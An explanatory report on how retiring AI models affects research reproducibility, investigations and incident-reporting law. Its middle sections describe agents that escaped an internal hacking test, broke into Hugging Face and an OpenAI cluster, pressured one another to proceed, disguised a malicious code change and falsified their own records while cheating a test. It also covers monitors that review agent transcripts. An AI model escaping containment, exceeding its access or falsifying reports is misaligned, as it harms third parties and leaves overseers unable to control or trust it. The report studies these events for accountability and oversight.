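Testing the successor would not settle the argument. If the successor treats all the names alike, the developer may have fixed the bias, or the original result may have been a quirk of those 20 names. If it shows the same gap, the original finding becomes more believable, but researchers still couldn't tell from its scores how an employer's instructions would have changed the old model's scores.

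*How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (Sarkar, 2026) describes a study that lost half its models within ten weeks. Sarkar had used one company's hosting service to test how consistently eight open-weight models could identify the structure of a prompt. The measurements ended on June 11, 2026, and on July 15 the company stopped serving four of the eight.

Sarkar had saved 293 raw outputs, enough for a new analysis. Sarkar compared them with the correct answers and found that about one in five of the items that models presented as copied from a prompt were not marked there. But Sarkar could not find out why a ninth model, from DeepSeek, had failed in all 27 recorded attempts. An earlier version of the paper had called DeepSeek's models inaccessible. Sarkar has withdrawn that claim and now suspects the study's own software, which cut off any answer that took longer than 60 seconds.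 Anyone can still download the model's weights, but running them elsewhere would not show how quickly the hosting company's computers responded in June.

Researchers look for old outputs from retired models. In October 2026, someone posted on OpenAI's forum asking for archived answers from a June 2023 snapshot of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI had shut down two years earlier. Nobody had replied by mid-November. Some answers survive in a public folder from Stanford NLP (2024), a university research group, which contains the snapshot's responses to a set of safety tests called AIR-Bench 2024. Researchers can use the folder to grade those answers differently, but it doesn't help if they need answers to other questions.

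### How many papers depend on retired models?

Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026) published the largest count so far in *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*. They used an open-weight model to list every model run for each of 74,029 papers published since 2018 in the ACL Anthology, an archive of research on language technology. They then looked up when OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had deprecated or shut down each closed model (one whose weights the company does not release). The results are as of June 24, 2026.

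| Papers | Number | Share of papers using a closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Used a closed model from the three companies | 20,575 | 100% |
| Used at least one version since deprecated | 14,723 | 71.6% |
| Used at least one version since shut down | 7,067 | 34.3% |
| Every such model since shut down | 1,348 | 6.6% |

The 71.6 percent figure is partly a forecast, because some of the deprecated models were still running. For the 34.3 percent, at least one closed model was no longer available, but most of those papers had also used a closed model that was still running, so researchers could repeat part of the work. For 1,348 papers, nobody could re-run any of the closed-model experiments through an official service.

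Dong and colleagues checked the list of models in two ways. They compared 425 entries from 100 papers with the papers themselves and found 94.6 percent accurate, but this would not have revealed models that the software had missed. They also repeated the whole extraction with a second model, and its results matched the first model's 96.7 percent of the time. This is reassuring, although both models could have missed the same entries.

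A bigger problem is that only 14 percent of the mentions of closed models named an exact snapshot. Where a paper named only a family, such as GPT-4, the team used the official dates for that family. It left out names too vague to date, such as "ChatGPT", so it considers its totals too low. Using family dates could also make the totals too high. OpenAI shut down one GPT-4 snapshot in March 2026 and another in October, so a paper that named only "GPT-4" might or might not have been repeatable in June.

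The share of papers that used a model since retired must be higher by now. OpenAI shut down GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo on October 23, according to endoflife.date. Dong and colleagues found GPT-4 in 6,513 papers. They also found 6,502 cases of GPT-4o, some of them in the same papers. OpenAI is due to shut down GPT-4o in January.

Medical researchers also depend heavily on closed models. In *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026) searched abstracts in the medical database PubMed. They found 8,931 mentions of the 50 most popular models across 5,242 papers, counting each model once per paper. In 42 percent of these cases, the provider had retired the model before the paper came out or was due to retire it within two years. For models with a known retirement date, the median time from publication to retirement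 was 538 days.

Only 2.9 percent of the mentions in these papers were of a model that had been retired before the paper was published. The share was far higher for some models. Of the 172 papers that mentioned Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 57 came out after Anthropic had retired it. Peer review can take up much of the time a model is available.

The 42 percent figure is also out of date. When Wolfrath and colleagues collected retirement dates in July 2026, GPT-4o had none, so they counted none of its 1,302 papers as at risk. GPT-4o now has a retirement date, and those papers published in the two years before that date belong in the at-risk group. The team also used a GPT-4o snapshot to read the abstracts, so other researchers eventually won't be able to repeat that step exactly. Dong and colleagues avoided this problem by using an open-weight model.

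### Retired models and missing files

Missing code or data often keeps researchers from repeating an experiment even before the model is retired. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues, 2025) examined 85 papers from two software engineering conferences held in 2024. Of these, 35 came with no code or data, and another 15 came with too little to be of use.

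Angermeir's team tried to reproduce the 18 papers that used OpenAI's models and seemed to include everything necessary. Only five of the experiments would run. The team partly reproduced two of those and could not reproduce the other three. Dong and colleagues overstate this result when they cite it as showing that none of 85 studies could be fully reproduced, since the team attempted only 18.

Of the 18 papers, six had missing files and six were affected by incompatible versions of other software. Retired models affected five papers according to the team's table, or "at least four" according to its text. A paper's authors can upload a missing file years later, but only the provider can restore a closed model.

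One of the five experiments shows how a missing version number and a retirement combine. The original paper had tested how well GPT-4 translates computer programs from one language to another, and reported that 79.9 percent of its translations from Python worked. In 15 repetitions, Angermeir and colleagues never got above 56 percent. The original authors had not specified a snapshot, so the team had used one from June 2023. The first result may have been wrong, or the two teams may have used different versions of GPT-4. (Angermeir's team chose not to ask the original authors for help, to keep its own work independent.)

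Researchers can no longer investigate the difference by running that snapshot through OpenAI's standard API. OpenAI's *Deprecation notice* listed it for shutdown on October 23, 2026, along with the GPT-3.5 snapshot that the team used for three of its other four experiments. Other researchers therefore can't repeat the reproduction attempt, but they can recheck its analysis because the results are still online.

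### Silent changes to models still in service

If a provider changes a model without announcing it, researchers can lose the original version before the model is retired. *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (Trišović, 2026) cites earlier research that found the behavior of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed within three months.

OpenAI promises not to make changes that affect a dated snapshot's output, but Angermeir and colleagues point out that nobody has yet shown how well this promise holds in practice. Dong and colleagues note that people who use a model through a cloud platform or reseller may get a different version or different default settings, or even a different model from the one advertised.

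Researchers can look for silent changes to a model by sending it the same prompts every week and saving the answers. If the answers differ much more from one week to the next than between two batches from the same day, something has probably changed. Without this record, a researcher who requests a model by name, as Sarkar did, cannot distinguish a hidden update from the model's ordinary inconsistency. Researchers can't start the record after the model is retired, because they can no longer collect its answers.

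### Does advance notice help?

In the best-known case of researchers losing a model at short notice, OpenAI announced on Monday, March 20, 2023, that it would stop supporting Codex that Thursday. Codex was a model that wrote computer code (OpenAI has since reused the name for its coding agent). About a hundred academic papers had used the model, according to AI Snake Oil's *OpenAI's policies hinder reproducible research on language models*.

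After much criticism, Sam Altman promised that researchers would keep their access to Codex, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI kills its Codex code model, recommends GPT3.5 instead*. But when Angermeir and colleagues tried to reproduce a paper that had relied mainly on Codex, the model was no longer available, and they could repeat only the part that used GPT-3.5 Turbo. In *The benefits of open-source AI*, Blankvoort (2026) still uses Codex as the main example of why researchers should prefer models they can copy.

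OpenAI usually gives six months' notice before retiring a model, so a research team has time to save more answers, which can be cheap. In a made-up example that accompanies their proposed reporting checklist, Dong and colleagues put the price of 45,000 very short requests to GPT-4o at about $11. Longer prompts cost more, and Angermeir's team paid about $30 each time it repeated the translation experiment. However, a team can save answers only to the questions it thinks of before the model is retired.

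Many people also fail to act on a notice. In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) searched the code-sharing site GitHub for code changes that moved software off a retired model. Kim matched 5,139 of them to official shutdown announcements and had two people check a sample of 300. After correcting for the false matches they found, Kim estimated that developers had made 82 percent of the switches after the shutdown date.

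That doesn't mean 82 percent of the programs had broken. The two checkers classified only 40 percent of the late switches as repairs to a working product, and some of the others were in software that nobody was using at the time. Kim's search terms also included the error message "model_not_found", which may have turned up disproportionately many late repairs. But the sample leaves out projects whose developers never switched.

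Developers who had longer notice switched earlier. With 60 to 114 days' notice, they made 89 percent of their switches away from Anthropic's models after the shutdown, compared with 13 percent for OpenAI's Assistants API, which had a year's notice. The comparison is imperfect because the Assistants API was a whole interface, and developers may plan further ahead for rewriting a program than for changing a model's name.

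About 8 percent of the genuine switches involved software that had failed silently. One program for identifying dog breeds kept running after the shutdown but answered "Golden Retriever" every time. In a research project, an error like that could end up in the data. A researcher could find it later from saved raw responses, but might not from a summary table alone.

### Lost evidence of past failings

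In the vale.rocks essay *AI Model History is Being Lost*, Declan Chidlow argues that retirement also makes companies less accountable. He writes that it removes access to models that might bring a company bad press, and prevents outsiders from tracking biases across model generations. "You can't verify facts with a model you can't test," he writes. His main example is the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, which the public knows only from papers, news reports and surviving conversations.

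Chidlow is right about the loss. When a company announces that its new model is half as biased as the old one, outsiders can check the claim independently only by querying both models or using suitable answers already collected from the old one. He also thinks that companies have an incentive to get rid of embarrassing models. That is plausible, but none of the studies above tests it. Dong, Wolfrath, Kim and their colleagues recorded when models went out of service but did not investigate why.

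Most retirements look routine. On October 23, OpenAI shut down 11 models and snapshots on its published list, including several reasoning models and an image generator, after about six months' notice. It will shut down GPT-5 and o3 on December 11, also with six months' notice. A company trying to hide one model's faults would have little need to retire all the others. Chidlow also lists ordinary reasons for retirement, starting with the arrival of a better model. But researchers lose the same opportunities for testing whatever the reason for a shutdown, so his point about accountability doesn't depend on the company's motive.

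A more serious objection is that researchers lose interest in old models anyway. Trišović tracked 62 language models through more than 108,000 papers that cited them. For each model, she measured how long the yearly number of papers using it stayed above half its peak. This period was 23 percent shorter with each later year of release. Models released after 2022 reached their peak within one or two years.

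Retirement is probably not the main cause of this decline. If it were, closed models should have fallen out of use noticeably faster than open-weight ones, which nobody can switch off. Trišović found that a model's release year mattered far more than whether its weights were open, though she studied only 62 models and could have missed a modest difference.

Some old results no longer matter. Few people need to repeat a 2023 test of how well GPT-3.5 answered exam questions, because they would now use a better model. But Trišović counted new uses of a model, which is a poor guide to how much people still rely on earlier findings about it. If a hospital adopted a procedure because of a study of GPT-4, doctors may need to check that study long after researchers have stopped using GPT-4 for new work. The same is true of the hypothetical hiring audit, because retiring the model doesn't reverse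 the applicants' rejections.

Open-weight models avoid part of the problem, since researchers can keep their own copies. Many already do this. Dong and colleagues found that 22,883 papers used at least one open-weight model, more than used a closed one. Most of those models were small enough to run on modest hardware. Researchers who rent access to an open-weight model can still be cut off, as Sarkar was. Developers usually keep the training data secret, so researchers can test a downloaded model but not fully explain it.

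An open-weight model is a good choice for sorting documents or labeling data, but it can't replace a closed model that is itself the subject of the research. For example, testing how much Llama flatters its users would reveal very little about what GPT-4o told ChatGPT users.

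## Can investigators and courts examine a model that has been shut down?

Investigators and courts can often examine the records a model left behind. They can test the model itself only if its developer kept a working copy and is willing or required to run it.

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped the closed environment of an internal hacking test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. They spent several days on the intrusion before Hugging Face shut them out. OpenAI then cut off access to the model mainly responsible, so outside investigators had to work from its records.

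### Locking the model away

About 95 percent of the agents in the attack were copies of an unreleased research model, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public. On July 28, OpenAI (2026) described the unreleased model as a prototype it had never meant to release, and said it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted it from research access".

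The restriction presumably means that ordinary research staff cannot ask for the key to the encrypted weights. OpenAI told the outside investigators that its own researchers could not use the model either. According to OpenAI's technical report, as quoted by CyberScoop, only "a small number of OpenAI personnel" had ever used it, for internal research.

Fortune (2026) suggested that the lockdown could mean OpenAI had slowed or stopped research in this area. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (August 26, 2026) listed the quarantine of the weights among the company's security measures. OpenAI had also delayed training runs for its newest models, so Fortune may have been partly right.

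OpenAI had good security reasons for doing this. The agents had found previously unknown flaws in other companies' software, and on July 19 they gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. Until the company rebuilt its defenses, it could not be confident of containing the model, even during a supervised test. Anyone who stole the weights could also have run a very capable hacking tool without OpenAI's safeguards.

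These reasons were strongest in the first few weeks. By August 26, OpenAI was slowly restarting some research under tighter controls. Letting an investigator exchange only text with the model, without giving the model tools or an internet connection, would have posed much less risk than the original test. The experiment would have been limited, since the model did its damage with tools, but still better than none.

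Because OpenAI encrypted the weights instead of deleting them, it could still restore the model for later scrutiny. In its July statement, the company did not say who holds the key or what would persuade it to run the model again.

### The terms of the outside investigation

METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. On July 29, the day after OpenAI announced the lockdown, METR and the company agreed on terms for an investigation. Two METR staff members conducted it with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit.

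The three investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, because OpenAI invited them back twice, first to answer questions about how it had selected the data and then to give them a more complete set. They ended up with about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. They also had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another, and interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

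OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions:

- Which models took part, and did OpenAI use them for anything besides testing?
- What instructions did the agents have?
- What did they do, and in what order?
- How did they reason, and how did their reasoning change?
- Did they take steps to conceal their actions?
- Did they work together, and how?
- Did the hacking test itself contribute to their behavior? (OpenAI asked for this one.)

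The investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information from their published report. OpenAI limited them to 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, although their private report to the company contained more than 100, and they had to paraphrase some of the others. OpenAI also removed some details of how it had trained and used the main model. The investigators wrote at the front of the published report that, except where noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing else important to their conclusions.

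METR took no payment, in line with its usual policy, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models to analyze the records. It valued that use at roughly $400,000.

The agreement left a lot out. The investigators were not to examine:

- whether the incident was part of a broader pattern
- whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances
- how the behavior arose in training, and how OpenAI could correct it
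- how well the safeguards worked and how far the security breach extended
- whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes were adequate
- earlier incidents during training, and the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own systems after July 13.

The lockdown does not explain these limits, because investigators could have studied most of the excluded subjects from documents and logs, without querying any model. The agreement also ruled out asking what GPT-5.6 Sol would have done in other circumstances, although it was still running and the investigators were using it every day.

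### What transcripts can't answer

The transcripts were good evidence of what had happened. METR could tell from them, for example, that more than 90 percent of the 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours before the attack joined it. METR could also check whether OpenAI had given it most of the relevant records, by picking 100 messages at random and trying to find the agent that had written each one. It concluded that agents in its dataset had written well over 95 percent of the relevant messages.

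Many transcripts were missing small parts, and in about 7 percent of them, the agents had falsified entries while experimenting with ways to cheat on their test. The investigators found only small, obvious falsifications, but they could not rule out ones that were harder to detect.

Even a perfect transcript records only what an agent did in the situation it was in. OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated to run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's system. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first one went ahead. The transcript doesn't show whether the first agent would have gone ahead without that message.

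With a working copy of the model, investigators could test whether the order affected its decision to attack. They would return the model to the same conversation just before the order arrived, then let it continue 100 times with the order and 100 times without it. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that it attacked 80 times with the order and 10 times without it. The order would clearly have mattered. Investigators could also change the target from Hugging Face to a simulated hospital, or tell the agent that a person was watching, to learn whether the model might have done something worse. They need to run the model for this because the transcripts contain no such cases.

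A few agents refused to take part, including one that called the others' behavior "clearly unethical". Comparing them with the agents that took part provides some clues, but it cannot isolate why they refused, because they may also have had different tasks, remaining computing budgets or messages to read.

Some hypothetical questions don't require the model. OpenAI ran its newer monitoring system on the old records and found that it would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This worked because the monitor only has to read what an agent has already written. (The result doesn't show how the agents would have behaved if they had known about the monitor.)

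OpenAI's second experiment did require running a model. The company built a test of how often a model compromises computer systems while attempting the same hacking tasks, and found that the rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model had ChatGPT's usual system prompt and supporting software. This result is encouraging, but OpenAI did not name the model it tested. It had quarantined the main model, so the result may come from another one.

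GPT-5.6 Sol would be a poor substitute for the research model. The two are similar in scale, but OpenAI had trained the research model to be unusually persistent and to collaborate with other agents, and both traits seem to have contributed to the attack.

### Critics and investigators on independence

Critics welcomed the investigation but thought three people were far too few for an incident of this size. They objected that OpenAI had set the dates and excluded the most important questions, and that the investigators could not experiment on the model behind nearly all the activity. Some refused to call the report independent, because OpenAI could redact it and decline to invite the same people next time. A few suspected a cover-up but offered no direct evidence.

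They also disliked how the investigators had read the transcripts. Many were millions of tokens (short pieces of text) long, so the team delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. METR counts this among the report's main limitations and found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent-looking description, and GPT-5.6 Sol did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators did not catch GPT-5.6 Sol lying, but they were not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

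The investigators called the exercise "an excellent precedent" and praised OpenAI's staff for being forthcoming. The later visits clearly improved their work. Until the third visit, for example, they thought a word that appeared throughout the messages referred to a stage of a project, but it was the name of one of the most important agents. OpenAI had no apparent obligation to let them return, and the final report is unflattering to the company.

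But they also wrote that worry about discouraging AI developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents had affected some of their decisions during drafting, editing and redaction, though they stand by their findings. The admission is to their credit, but it also supports the critics' main point, because investigators who depend on a company's invitation have a reason to be gentle with it. Their findings about what the agents did are probably sound, since they had raw records to check, but their praise of the arrangement deserves more caution.

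In late July, Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, asked OpenAI to release the details of the attack so that others in the industry could study them, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. OpenAI published a long technical report a month later.

### What state investigators can demand

State attorneys general can investigate without an invitation by issuing subpoenas, which are legal orders to hand over evidence. Several were already investigating OpenAI before the intrusion. On June 12, a month before it, New York's attorney general served the company with a subpoena on behalf of a coalition of states. The subpoena covered advertising, health data and many other subjects, including deep learning models, according to Reuters' *OpenAI under investigation by group of state attorneys general, source says* (2026).

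On August 3, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 other attorneys general wrote to Sam Altman about the intrusion. They asked OpenAI to preserve all potentially relevant documents and data, including all materials about the "pre-release model". They warned that a court could otherwise impose sanctions for spoliation, the loss or destruction of evidence.

Alabama followed on August 24 with a subpoena under its law against deceptive trade practices. An OpenAI spokesperson responded that the company was conducting a thorough review and would share a technical report with the relevant authorities, according to a CNN story carried by KQ2.

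The Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) contains 16 requests. They cover much of what OpenAI had excluded from the outside investigation, such as other unauthorized intrusions by its models, the safety measures it had in place, and the names of employees who had raised concerns about testing. One request is for all materials relating to the locked-away model.

| Question | METR and Redwood | Alabama Attorney General | Could saved records answer it? |
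|---|---|---|---|
| What did the agents do to Hugging Face? | Investigated | Requested records | Yes, mostly |
| Were there similar incidents? | Out of scope | Requested records | Yes, if OpenAI logged them |
| Did OpenAI's safeguards and staff respond well? | Out of scope | Requested records | Mostly |
| How did the behavior arise in training? | Out of scope | Probably covered by the request about the model | Partly; confirming a cause may take new training runs |
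| Would the model have done worse in other circumstances? | Out of scope | No request to test it | No |

Alabama's request for "all materials" is broad enough that it might include the weights, but the state evidently had documents in mind. It told OpenAI to deliver them as page images, on discs or external hard drives, with no more than 1,000 images in a folder. The state did not ask OpenAI in any of its 16 requests to run the model or to let the state's experts run it. Even if Alabama received the weights, it would need the encryption key, powerful computers and very secure storage.

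A subpoena can still recover records that an invited investigator never sees. On July 6, OpenAI replaced an internal server on which the agents had been leaving messages. OpenAI told METR that this had erased the earlier messages, and the investigators saw only one transcript from before the change. But OpenAI wrote in its technical report that it had preserved the old server's storage on July 5. Both statements could be true if the new server started empty and the old data is in an archive, which an attorney general could subpoena.

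Alabama also told OpenAI to report any loss of relevant documents immediately. For each document that no longer exists, the company must identify who destroyed it, when, how and why. This would let the state learn that someone had deleted a model, though it would not bring the model back.

California's attorney general also opened an investigation in September, then served a subpoena for more details about the security of OpenAI's models (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). Duball mentions reports that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, was likely to escalate its own inquiry into OpenAI and other developers. Delaware had issued a subpoena too by early November (Baker, 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*). Delaware has particular influence because its justice department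 approved OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit structure a year earlier.

The public may learn less from these inquiries than from METR. Attorneys general usually keep what they collect confidential unless they sue, and a company can withhold communications with its lawyers. Attorneys general also rely on the company to report incidents it has not made public, unless an incident-reporting law gives them another source.

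### Does a duty to preserve evidence keep a model usable?

In US federal courts, a company generally has to start preserving relevant evidence once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit. If it then fails to take reasonable care and loses electronic evidence that can't be replaced, a judge can order measures to repair the damage to the other side's case. The harshest penalties, such as telling a jury to presume that the lost evidence was unfavorable, require proof that the company intended to deprive its opponent of the evidence. State courts have their own rules.

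After August 3, OpenAI could hardly argue that it did not expect legal action over the July model. Encrypting the model's weights does not in itself destroy evidence, because the company can decrypt them, but losing the key would have the same effect as deleting the weights.

However, a developer that retires a model before anyone complains about it usually has no pending or expected lawsuit, so this duty does not stop it from deleting the weights. If it does delete them, and people discover a year later that the model had been giving dangerous medical advice, they can examine only the surviving records.

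Preserving a model's output also doesn't preserve the model. In May 2025, a federal magistrate judge handling copyright suits by The New York Times and others ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT output it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI objected that this would compromise its users' privacy, and its obligation to keep new output ended that September. Such an order lets lawyers search what the model wrote, but it doesn't let them ask the model new questions.

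Federal rules let each side in a lawsuit ask to inspect, copy, test or sample the other side's electronic data. A plaintiff could argue that this includes querying a model that has been shut down but is still stored. The judge would have to weigh the value of the test against its cost and danger, and could require experts to work on the company's premises under a confidentiality order. An ordinary chatbot would be much easier to test this way than a model that had just broken into another company's systems.

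Investigators might need more than a model's weights to reproduce what it did. The families suing over GPT-4o, for example, would need the version each person talked to, along with its system prompt and the details ChatGPT had stored about that person. To recreate the July incident, investigators would need a copy of OpenAI's old test network and an imitation of Hugging Face's servers, with the original flaws in place. If a request covers only the weights, a company can comply with it and still leave experts unable to reproduce what happened.

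### Orders to delete models

Sometimes the government itself requires a company to destroy a model. The FTC has done this in several settlements with companies it accused of misusing people's data.

In 2021, the FTC settled with Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever. The agency alleged that Everalbum had misled users about face recognition and had kept the photos of people who had deactivated their accounts. The settlement required the company to delete those photos, along with the face recognition models it had developed using customers' pictures.

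In 2022, WW, formerly Weight Watchers, settled FTC allegations that its weight-loss app for children had collected data from users under 13 without proper parental consent. WW paid $1.5 million and agreed to destroy the data and any algorithms derived from it.

The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to look for suspected shoplifters. According to the FTC, the system wrongly flagged thousands of customers and produced more false matches in stores in mostly Black and Asian neighborhoods. Under a 2023 settlement, Rite Aid had to stop using such surveillance for five years and delete the images it had collected and any algorithms developed from them.

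The argument for ordering a company to delete a model as well as its training data is strong. If the company had to delete only the data, it could keep profiting from a model it should never have been able to build. The model may also reveal some of the private information in that data. Deleting the model ends both problems and is easier to enforce than a promise not to use it.

Deletion can also prevent later inspection. If the necessary images and algorithms were gone, a customer whom Rite Aid had wrongly accused could not have an expert test the system on his photograph, and a researcher could not measure its error rates for different groups. They would have to rely on old alerts and internal reports, which might not show how accurate the system was, because the FTC said that Rite Aid had failed to test its accuracy properly. All three companies settled, so their models were not examined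 at a public trial either.

FTC deletion orders often let a company keep material that a court or government agency requires, including evidence for a pending lawsuit. This exception protects people who have already sued, but not those who don't yet know that a model harmed them. The FTC could arrange for experts to test a model before the deletion deadline and save the results, which would help in later cases that involve the same questions.

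## What must developers report under current law?

As of early December 2026, the main AI laws in California, New York and the European Union rarely require a developer to report that it has withdrawn a model. They require developers to publish some information when releasing a powerful model, and to report certain serious incidents to a government office, usually in confidence. If no such incident has occurred, a developer can normally cancel or retire a model without telling anyone why.

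### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has applied since January 1, 2026. It covers frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations (100 trillion trillion), including later fine-tuning. Some duties apply only to large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue the year before. A startup like Scatter Lab would be exempt from all of these duties.

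When a frontier developer releases a new or substantially modified model, it must publish a short report with the release date, the intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. A system card can serve as this report. A model counts as deployed only once the developer makes it available to a third party for use, and sharing it mainly for testing doesn't count. So a developer that cancels a model before release doesn't have to publish the report.

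Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state. There are four kinds:

- someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk actually causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

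A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

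The developer must report an incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The state's form requires only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. Members of the public can also file reports through the portal described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page.

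The public can't obtain these reports under California's public records law. From January 1, 2027, the office must produce a yearly summary for the governor and legislature, with the companies' names removed. A reader of the summary may learn that an incident happened, but not which model was involved or whether its developer withdrew it.

SB 53 does little to preserve evidence. A developer may redact trade secrets and security details from the documents it publishes, but must keep the unredacted versions for five years. The law imposes no comparable duty to keep test results, conversations or model weights.

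The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A company might break this rule if it blamed low usage for withdrawing a model while hiding evidence of such a risk. The rule would not cover a false reason for withdrawing a chatbot that told offensive jokes, because those are not a catastrophic risk.

Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation for large developers. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but they face no penalties under SB 53.

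### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed the act on December 19, 2025, and the final amendment on March 27, 2026. The amendment, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, replaced the original text with one that closely follows SB 53, with the same size thresholds, release reports, definition of an incident and five-year rule for redacted material.

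New York's deadline is much shorter: developers must report within 72 hours of determining that an incident has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe it has. The second condition makes it harder for a company to delay reporting by prolonging its investigation. Reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services and are also exempt from public records requests. Penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations.

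The new office can also write regulations, and may consider requiring more information after an incident. It could therefore ask what the developer did with the model afterwards, without a new law. California's emergency office has no such general power under SB 53.

### Did the attack on Hugging Face count?

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face was the first prominent test of the shared definition. Jonathan Snow of California's emergency office said at an August 10 hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. A spokesperson for the office added that SB 53 wasn't meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

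Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, had reached a more cautious conclusion in July. Three of the four kinds of incident require serious harm, which left only deception. The lawyers then considered each part of that definition:

- **Did the models deceive OpenAI?** Perhaps. They had bypassed restrictions and tried to pass a test with stolen answers, but the public did not yet know whether they had tried to hide it.
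- **Was it outside a test designed to provoke such behavior?** Arguably, since OpenAI was testing hacking skills in a closed environment and did not intend an attack on a real company.
- **Did it show a materially increased catastrophic risk?** This was the hardest part to satisfy. The attack injured nobody and did limited financial damage, far below the law's threshold for a catastrophe.

METR's investigation, published later in August, added to the evidence of deception by finding that agents had falsified parts of their own records. This helps show that the first part of the definition is met, but not the third, so Snow's conclusion may still be correct.

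Arnold and Llerena's main criticism is that a developer often can't tell whether an incident involved deception or a greater risk until someone has investigated it. The law requires a report only when those facts are present, but reports are supposed to help the government discover them. A broader definition would produce more reports of minor problems, but Arnold and Llerena point out that each report is short and easy to write. They would require reports of unexpected behavior, advanced abilities in dangerous fields and failures of safeguards, even if nobody was hurt. Illinois has adopted the same definition as California and New York, so it has the same problem.

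OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. On September 18, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) described the order as reviving parts of a bill he had vetoed in 2024. The agencies had until November 16 to recommend changes, including broader incident reporting, according to Moses's *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (2026). Those recommendations don't change what developers must report today.

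It is also hard to know whether companies obey the existing rules. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the law as a first step meant to generate evidence for later policy. Singer, Bateman and colleagues think California still needs to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

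### The EU's rules for general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, and for general-purpose models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude. The European Commission (2025) explained in draft guidance that Article 73 requires reports of serious incidents involving high-risk systems, while Article 55 requires them from providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk".

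A model is presumed to have systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The duties for these models have applied since August 2, 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2, 2026. Developers have until August 2, 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2, 2025. GPT-4o is one of these models, but its last API snapshots are due to be withdrawn before the 2027 deadline.

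At release, providers must publish a summary of the content they used for training. Most of the safety information goes to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* sets out the details. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) drafted its safety chapter. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code, and Meta has refused. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the AI Act and show compliance in some other way.

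Before releasing a model, signatories send the AI Office a report on its risks, the measures taken against them and any external evaluations. They must also report serious incidents that the model has caused or probably caused, directly or indirectly. The deadline runs from when the company learns of its model's involvement and depends on the harm:

| Harm | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
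| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

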